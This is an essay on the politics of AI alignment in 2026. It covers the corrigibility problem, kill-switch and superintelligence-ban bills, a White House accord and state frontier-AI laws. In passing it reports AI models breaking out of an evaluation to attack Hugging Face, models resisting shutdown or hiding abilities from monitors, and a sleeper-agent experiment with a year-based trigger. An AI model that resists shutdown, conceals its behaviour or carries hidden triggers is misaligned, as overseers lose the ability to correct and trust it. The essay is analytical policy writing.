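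Because the offices differed only in which email they received, the experiment can show that a message's content led people in those offices to look further, but not that they learned anything, changed their minds or drafted a law. The messages also came from a think tank rather than the news. Still, stories worked at least as well as facts, which may help explain why alignment was at a disadvantage for so long. Campaigners against facial recognition could name a man who had spent a night in jail, while alignment researchers had the example of a boat going in circles. It was not until July 2026 that they could point to a break-in at a real company.

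### From the shutdown problem to a kill switch

In 2015 Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues published a paper on what they called corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. Arithmetic shows why this is difficult to achieve. Suppose a machine gets 100 points for finishing its job and nothing if someone switches it off first, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will. Its expected score is 70. If it loses 1 point by disabling the switch, its expected score rises to 99, so a machine that plans well will do so.

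The designer could reward the machine for shutting down, but if it gets 150 points for that, it will try to make someone press the switch, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If both rewards are set at 100 instead, the machine gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. It would not give up any points to disable the switch, but it also would not give up any to repair a broken one, and it would have no reason to put a working switch in any other machine it built. Soares and his co-authors analysed proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

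The following year Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a different approach, in which the machine is unsure what its owner wants. Such a machine can benefit from leaving its off switch alone, because the owner's decision to press it is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwanted. The benefit shrinks as the machine becomes surer of what the owner wants, or if the owner often makes mistakes.

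The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would regulate companies rather than the design of their AI systems. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

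The bill's definitions keep a surprising amount of the technical idea. The incidents it lists include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down and a system hiding its abilities or intentions from a monitor. The bill also comes close to defining misalignment when it lists a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". In a Reuters report from the day of the announcement, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) described the same scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. This small change leaves out the goal, which is what concerns alignment researchers. A system with the wrong goal will keep finding new ways to pursue it, whereas an unintended action may be an accident that happens once.

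The bill does not address the problem raised in 2015, that a model might resist being shut down. A company could comply by keeping the power to turn off its own servers, whether or not its model would try to stop it. That is probably enough for a model that cannot leave those servers, but it would not be enough for a superintelligence that had foreseen the order and copied itself elsewhere. The department also could not order a shutdown until an incident had occurred. Resisting a shutdown counts as an incident, so in the worst case officials would be ordering a company to shut down a system because it had already prevented a shutdown.

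The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face that its sponsors used to promote it. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they promised that the bill addressed the problems behind the attack. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI wrote that its models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A government lawyer could argue that a test stops being structured once the model has broken out of it, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a court might have to decide.

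The attack did not inspire the bill. The draft is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the sponsors added the attack as an example later. News coverage gave them a vivid reason for a bill they had already decided to propose.

A switch also appeals to people who disagree about much else. In the sponsors' announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to the brakes on a car and predicted that it would let American AI "accelerate". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned worldwide, called the bill a great step but wrote that addressing the risk of extinction needed more work.

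### From a missing method to a ban

OpenAI admitted in July 2023 that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligence. Training at the time relied heavily on people's judgements of a model's answers, which works only if people can recognise a good answer. If a system designs a computer chip that no engineer can understand, engineers can judge whether the design looks good but not whether it is safe. OpenAI gave a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to find a solution, but disbanded it after ten months when both men left. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for this problem either.

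The argument for a ban is that nobody should build such a system if nobody knows how to control it. Bernie Sanders came to it partly through data centres. Earlier in 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed halting their construction to give Congress time to write safety rules, Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, construction would resume only after Congress had passed a law to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". Someone could therefore support the pause because of electricity bills without having an opinion about superintelligence.

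Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) calls "the corporate death penalty". By the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the regulator was to be a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

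The sponsors kept the central concern about control. Their bill covers any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". But they also defined superintelligence more broadly than researchers usually do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while researchers usually reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If so, the bill's permanent ban might apply to a product already on sale.

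The conditions for ending a halt also changed. Researchers who want a halt because no method of control exists would naturally end it when someone finds one. The Future of Life Institute's letter of October 2025 set a similar condition, broad scientific agreement on safety. The Sanders–Casar bill doesn't tie either of its restrictions to technical progress. Its pause on advanced AI would end once a regulator had written its rules, and its ban on superintelligence would continue even if researchers had solved the control problem.

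Sanders also gave a different reason for acting, which was that the companies themselves admit they do not fully understand their technology. He did not explain why training might produce the wrong goals. His office quoted the companies' past promises, among them OpenAI's to "halt further development" of systems it could not make safe. This is a good way to persuade a legislator who will never read a technical paper, but it makes the case depend on what companies choose to admit, and an executive who expects a ban has good reason to admit less.

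### Questions that have stayed with specialists

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in January 2024 that shows why good behaviour in a test may prove little. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training models on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the trigger and hiding the behaviour.

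Anthropic deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment does not show that a model would develop the behaviour unaided. But a tester who didn't know about the trigger, and whose prompts always gave the year as 2023, would have found nothing wrong. Running more of these tests would not have helped, because a safe model and a model with a hidden trigger would both pass all of them. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by disguising tests as ordinary work and by examining a model's internal calculations for signs of concealment. Neither method is yet reliable enough for a regulator to depend on.

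The kill-switch bill comes closest to addressing this problem by listing concealment as an incident, but it excludes concealment during a structured test. A company would therefore not have to report a model merely for pretending to be harmless during an evaluation. The Sanders–Casar bill relies on the problem already being solved. It would have a federal agency monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, and the agency could do neither if a model could hide what it can do.

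Another question that has hardly spread beyond specialists is how to find out what goal a system has learned, as opposed to what it was rewarded for. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research told a meeting of video creators in Berkeley that ordinary people do not talk about "mesa-optimizers", a technical term for trained systems that pursue goals of their own. "No one will understand you," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He had more success telling strangers in bars and airports that everyone might die.

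Legislators can require an off switch or ban a product, then check whether companies have complied. They can't require companies to use a reliable test for hidden goals until somebody invents one. Officials can fund the research, as the White House proposed in 2016, but a research grant attracts little press attention and gives a senator little to announce. Vocabulary is probably a smaller obstacle, since few voters could define "superintelligence" before 2026 either.

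### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics have a more serious complaint, which is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." A committee of the British House of Lords took a similar view, though it did not rule out catastrophe. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee warned that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and images of child sexual abuse.

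The strongest argument that concern about extinction crowds out present harms is that officials have limited time, committees can hold only so many hearings, and legislatures pass few laws about any one technology. Extinction sounds so much worse than a wrongful arrest that people who take it seriously will tend to put everything else second. Companies may welcome those priorities, because rules for machines that do not yet exist cost them less than rules for the products they sell now. People already harmed by today's systems lose out, and they seldom have lobbyists.

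Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

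As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. Participants in all groups thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

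One result pointed the other way, but it was probably a fluke. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few will appear to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, the P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. When they asked the same question in the third and largest experiment, they found a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction.

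*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured people's reactions immediately after they read a few headlines, not the effect of months of coverage. The ratings also let people score every danger highly, since worrying more about one did not require worrying less about another.

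Legislators have limited time. A committee that spends Tuesday morning on superintelligence cannot spend it on facial recognition, even if its members are concerned about both. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong made this kind of choice by preferring to leave the subject to a select committee. How talk about extinction affects such decisions remains unknown, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a review of the dispute. Measuring the effect would require counting hearings, staff hours and bills on present harms before and after a surge of such talk, preferably in several legislatures exposed to different amounts of it.

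The indirect evidence leans against critics' claim that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their argument into steps, one of which is that such talk leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future technology. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But both could have grown because AI itself became more important, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition.

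Critics can find bills that neglect present harms more easily than they can blame fear of extinction for the neglect. In June 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen attacked the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. The group complained that the proposal did nothing about discrimination, fraud or deepfakes, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. It also said that large technology companies were celebrating the bill, which suggests that industry influence was a more likely cause of these omissions than fear of extinction.

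Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to both sides of the dispute over AI safety had polarised the field. She said policymakers now see safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Hoes and Gilardi's results do not count against her account, because it does not require anyone to worry less about discrimination.

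### What voters and the House put first

In the Seismic Foundation's research on public worries about AI, job losses and damage to human relationships ranked above existential risk. To find messages that would work better, two of the foundation's staff and their colleagues tested some on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that concern rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as unemployment or poor mental health. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily picture themselves in a story about extinction.

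This research predates Coxon's resignation, and the order may have changed since. It comes from people who want the public to take extinction seriously, so they had no motive to find that extinction came last. If campaigners follow their advice, legislators will hear more about jobs and relationships from groups whose main worry is extinction. That would make crowding out less likely, but Congress could end up passing laws about chatbots and employment that do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

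Officials do not simply follow the public's ranking either. Jobs came near the top, yet neither the kill-switch bill nor the proposed ban on superintelligence is mainly about employment. Speaker Mike Johnson chose a narrow bill about data centres as the AI bill the House would vote on before the November elections. Extinction was dominating cable news that week, but he did not schedule a hearing on it, which suggests that news coverage does not directly set the order of business. Data centres had drawn protests for months and affected particular districts, and a bill about them was ready for a vote.

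The choice is weak evidence about Johnson's priorities, because House leaders usually plan floor votes well ahead and he had only four sitting days to fill. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought the reason was that the Speaker did not care. "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated," he told Solender.

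## What the attention turned into and whether it lasts

The House passed Speaker Johnson's data-centre bill on 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned. The bill would require state utility regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. Saxena (2026) reported the next day, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. After the previous wave of attention, members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to a Brennan Center count cited in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*.

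Attention can also lead to statements, voluntary commitments and institutions, which differ from laws mainly in being easier to undo. A politician can stop repeating a statement, and a company can drop a promise, without anyone's approval. Closing an institution is harder because the government has to dismiss its staff and find someone else to do the work, and repealing a law requires winning a vote.

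### What survived from 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was binding, but a later president could cancel it with a signature. According to the White House (2024), federal agencies reported finishing all the tasks due in its first nine months on schedule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. Fifteen companies had also made voluntary commitments in 2023, including testing by outside experts, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Nobody cancelled those commitments, but no agency could fine a company for ignoring them.

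The US Commerce Department founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" as Britain had done, but kept it open. When Claude Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026, the department already had people who knew how to test frontier models.

The summits that began at Bletchley Park lasted by shifting their focus away from safety. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, contrasts Bletchley's emphasis on safety with the February 2026 declaration from New Delhi, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty,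 and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Kratsios's speech.

One promise from the summits outlasted this change. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a later political turn against regulation, but also an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish such frameworks. California made them compulsory in the law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. That law grew out of the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. On the day of the veto, he announced that a group of academics would advise the state, and legislators later drew on their report.

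The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of attention turning into binding law. It had been in preparation since 2021, but the first draft hardly dealt with general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and according to CSIS the EU "scrambled to modify" it in 2023. Duties for the makers of such models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Legislators could act quickly because a bill was already in front of them, which fits Kingdon's account of how policy changes.

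In the US House, a bipartisan task force on AI published a long report in December 2024. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Johnson now says technological progress has made the report's proposals obsolete. The task force's leaders, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, kept working on AI. On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models, and Lieu introduced his kill-switch bill.

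### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord asks each company for four layers of checks, including evaluation by outsiders and review by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

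The signatories also promised to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, according to Duball. A term from the forums now appeared in an agreement between a president and the largest AI companies, but with a narrow meaning. In December the White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That covers the attack on Hugging Face, but not a model that pursues the wrong goal in some other way, such as by misleading its supervisors.

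The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline even if its auditor never reported anything.

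The companies agreed these dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton's vice chairs include Emil Michael, who had dismissed the September warnings as fear of change, and Andrew Ferguson, who had doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for regulation.

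The evidence that Coxon's resignation caused the accord is thin. Basu presents the accord as a response to a run of AI safety failures, and Duball cites the cyber incidents and the developers' own calls for a slower pace. US policy had also been changing for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), written in July, dated a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the announcement of Mythos in April. By 2 June Trump had issued an order on reviewing frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI both called an important step (Fortune, 2026). That month the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned. The accord restrains the companies much less than the export controls did.

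The attention to AI risk in September may explain the accord's form better than it explains why there was an accord at all. In August the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models with several AI companies but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). Eight weeks later Trump gathered the companies' leaders for photographs and a public agreement that takes a minute to read. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a secret framework could not have reassured voters who had spent three weeks hearing that AI might kill everyone.

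### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
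| Who tests models | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | no binding federal safety standards | approval before release | government safety standards, plus liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Status | revised bill | introduced | discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June, before the September alarm. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill with five cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced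 AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. So would the other two proposals, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The SAFE AI Act most clearly reflects the debate that followed the resignation. It would let CAISI, the renamed safety institute, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI. In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei had asked for limits on the pace and for outside evaluators inside the companies. The draft probably draws more on that essay than on Coxon's posts, which proposed a ban. Amodei's idea was not entirely new, since in mid-June the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had carried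 a headline about Anthropic's proposal for the industry to slow down collectively.

The midterm elections are another possible cause. The newsletter's headline on 10 November was that they had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, and legislators may have read the results the same way. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the votes from the effect of the September news, which may itself have affected the votes.

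None of the proposals is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Trump, who could veto a bill, still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, according to Duball. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not apply for another 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once.

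### State laws from before September

Binding rules advanced further in the states. Governors had signed the three main laws on frontier AI before Coxon resigned.

| State | Signed | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York | December 2025 | January 2027 | similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
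| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027 | similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require such audits. The resignation did not influence these laws, and the accord followed ideas already in circulation. The News International notes that state and federal draft rules include both internal controls and outside audits.

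The attention may still have helped protect the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as these three do. If the September alarm helped persuade legislators to drop that clause, its largest effect on binding law so far was to preserve existing laws. But the sponsors have not said why they dropped it, and objections were already strong in July, when Bullock judged that the clause made an otherwise good draft do more harm than good.

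### Britain's proposal and the US–China dialogue

Six days before Coxon resigned, the G20 group of large economies issued a statement in Chapel Hill, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping people in control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

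The emphasis shifted from prosperity in the September text to control in the November one, as one would expect if the alarm had changed the agenda. But the texts also had different hosts, which could also explain the shift. The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, had rejected global governance of AI in February, while Britain had founded the series of safety summits. The Manchester Compact is so far only a plan to negotiate a statement, and because the G20 decides by consensus, one reluctant member could weaken that statement.

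There is even less reason to credit the resignation with the dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Trump and President Xi had already discussed guardrails in May. The dialogue followed another summit between them in September, and governments plan such meetings months ahead. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was resisting cooperation despite the progress with Xi. After the two met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

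### Three months of attention

Measuring whether attention has lasted requires counting the same thing in the same way every week. No good series of searches, news stories or mentions in Congress is available for September to December 2026, and such a series would be easy to misread. Google Trends, which tracks searches, sets the highest point in any period to 100. If searches about AI and extinction stood at 2 in August, 100 in the week of the resignation and 10 in December, a sceptic could cite a 90 per cent fall from the peak and a campaigner a fivefold rise since August. Mentions in the House would have dropped in October whatever members thought, because the House was in recess.

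Headlines from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter give a rough idea of how the subject changed. The newsletter led with the resignation on 15 September, the US–China dialogue two weeks later and the accord on 13 October. Next came fears of a "Hackpocalypse" caused by AI-driven cybersecurity problems, then the midterms, and on 24 November accusations that Anthropic was being reckless as it sold shares to the public. Because the newsletter always covers AI safety, its headlines don't measure how many people were paying attention, but they do show specialists turning from a warning about extinction to hacking, elections and companies. Congress also worked on AI in the first week of December, but its most heated hearings were about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally.

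In Downs's scheme, September looks like the second stage, in which people discover a problem with alarm and expect to solve it quickly. There was little euphoria, except perhaps at the White House, where Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that trust and innovation were "not in conflict". Some people had begun to face the costs, which is the third stage. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Slowing down would put some of that valuation at risk. We can't tell whether the fourth stage, declining interest, has begun without a proper count.

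Three months is also too short a time to judge. At the end of August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Senate forums, a presidential order and an international summit were all on the way. But public concern was lower by November, and by early 2025 the order had been revoked and the summits had a new subject.

### Institutions after the attention fades

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, examined what bursts of attention leave behind. They counted news articles and congressional hearings over many decades on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. Attention came in bursts, separated by long periods when policy changed little. Like Downs, they found that interest fades but the bodies created at its height often remain. They put more weight than he did on what follows,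 because those bodies can shape decisions for decades while few people are paying attention.

What such a body does depends on the public mood when it was created. Americans' enthusiasm for atomic energy after the Second World War led Congress to create the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, which came to both promote and regulate nuclear power. A committee of mostly friendly legislators supervised it. When critics drew attention to the dangers in the late 1960s and 1970s, other committees, the courts and the states became involved. The criticism led Congress to abolish the commission in 1974 and strip the original committee of its powers three years later.

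CAISI fits the hopeful side of this account. It lost its original name but kept its staff and expertise, and legislators now want to give it legal powers it lacked in 2023. The Super Intelligence Force may also last, but Baumgartner and Jones's history suggests that if it does, it will keep its founders' outlook. Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." A permanent body with that outlook could make stricter rules harder to pass.

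The more pessimistic view is that interest will fall and little will get done. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often calm the public with gestures while organised interests get most of what they want. Much of the record since 2023 fits his argument. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that promised testing by outside experts in 2023, and three years later all four promised to hire outside auditors. If voters take the second promise as proof that someone is dealing with the problem, Congress could feel pressure for less time.

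Both readings of 2023 are partly right. The measures that lasted were backed by a statute or had a staff whose work later officials found useful. Measures that depended on one president or one host government did not last in their original form. By 6 December, the attention since September had led to a task force and several promises in Washington, but no federal statute.

### The costs of sudden attention

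Legislators who want to act before attention fades may pass a poor law. In October *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. He feared that if it passed, Congress would be unlikely to pass another AI law soon. Congress passed none of its 150 AI bills after the last wave of attention, and the three current proposals are stricter than the June draft, so delay seems more likely than a hasty law. But a weak bill that the industry supports would face less opposition than a strong one, so it would be more likely to pass quickly.

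Attention can also divide the parties. In July the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both. In December Obernolte was still discussing the revised bill with Trahan but had not sponsored it, and Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three proposals. Basu calls Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's movement. But elections can also push parties to compete for the same voters. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill, has urged his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Moran already supported safeguards before September, so his position is weak evidence that other Republicans will follow.

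Some alignment researchers worry most that the attention will lead to a loss of credibility if no disaster follows. Optimists expect AI to keep producing impressive and disturbing results, so they think few people will conclude that the early warnings were about nothing. Pessimists think that systems people find useful every day will come to seem harmless, and that many people will then blame the alarmists for delaying something good.

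Events since 2023 have so far supported the optimists. No catastrophe followed the first wave of warnings, yet the warning drew a much larger response in 2026, after AI had become more capable and AI agents had broken into real companies. Warnings that give dates are riskier, and many people will remember Coxon's remark about the end of 2027 as a firm prediction. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due in 2028.
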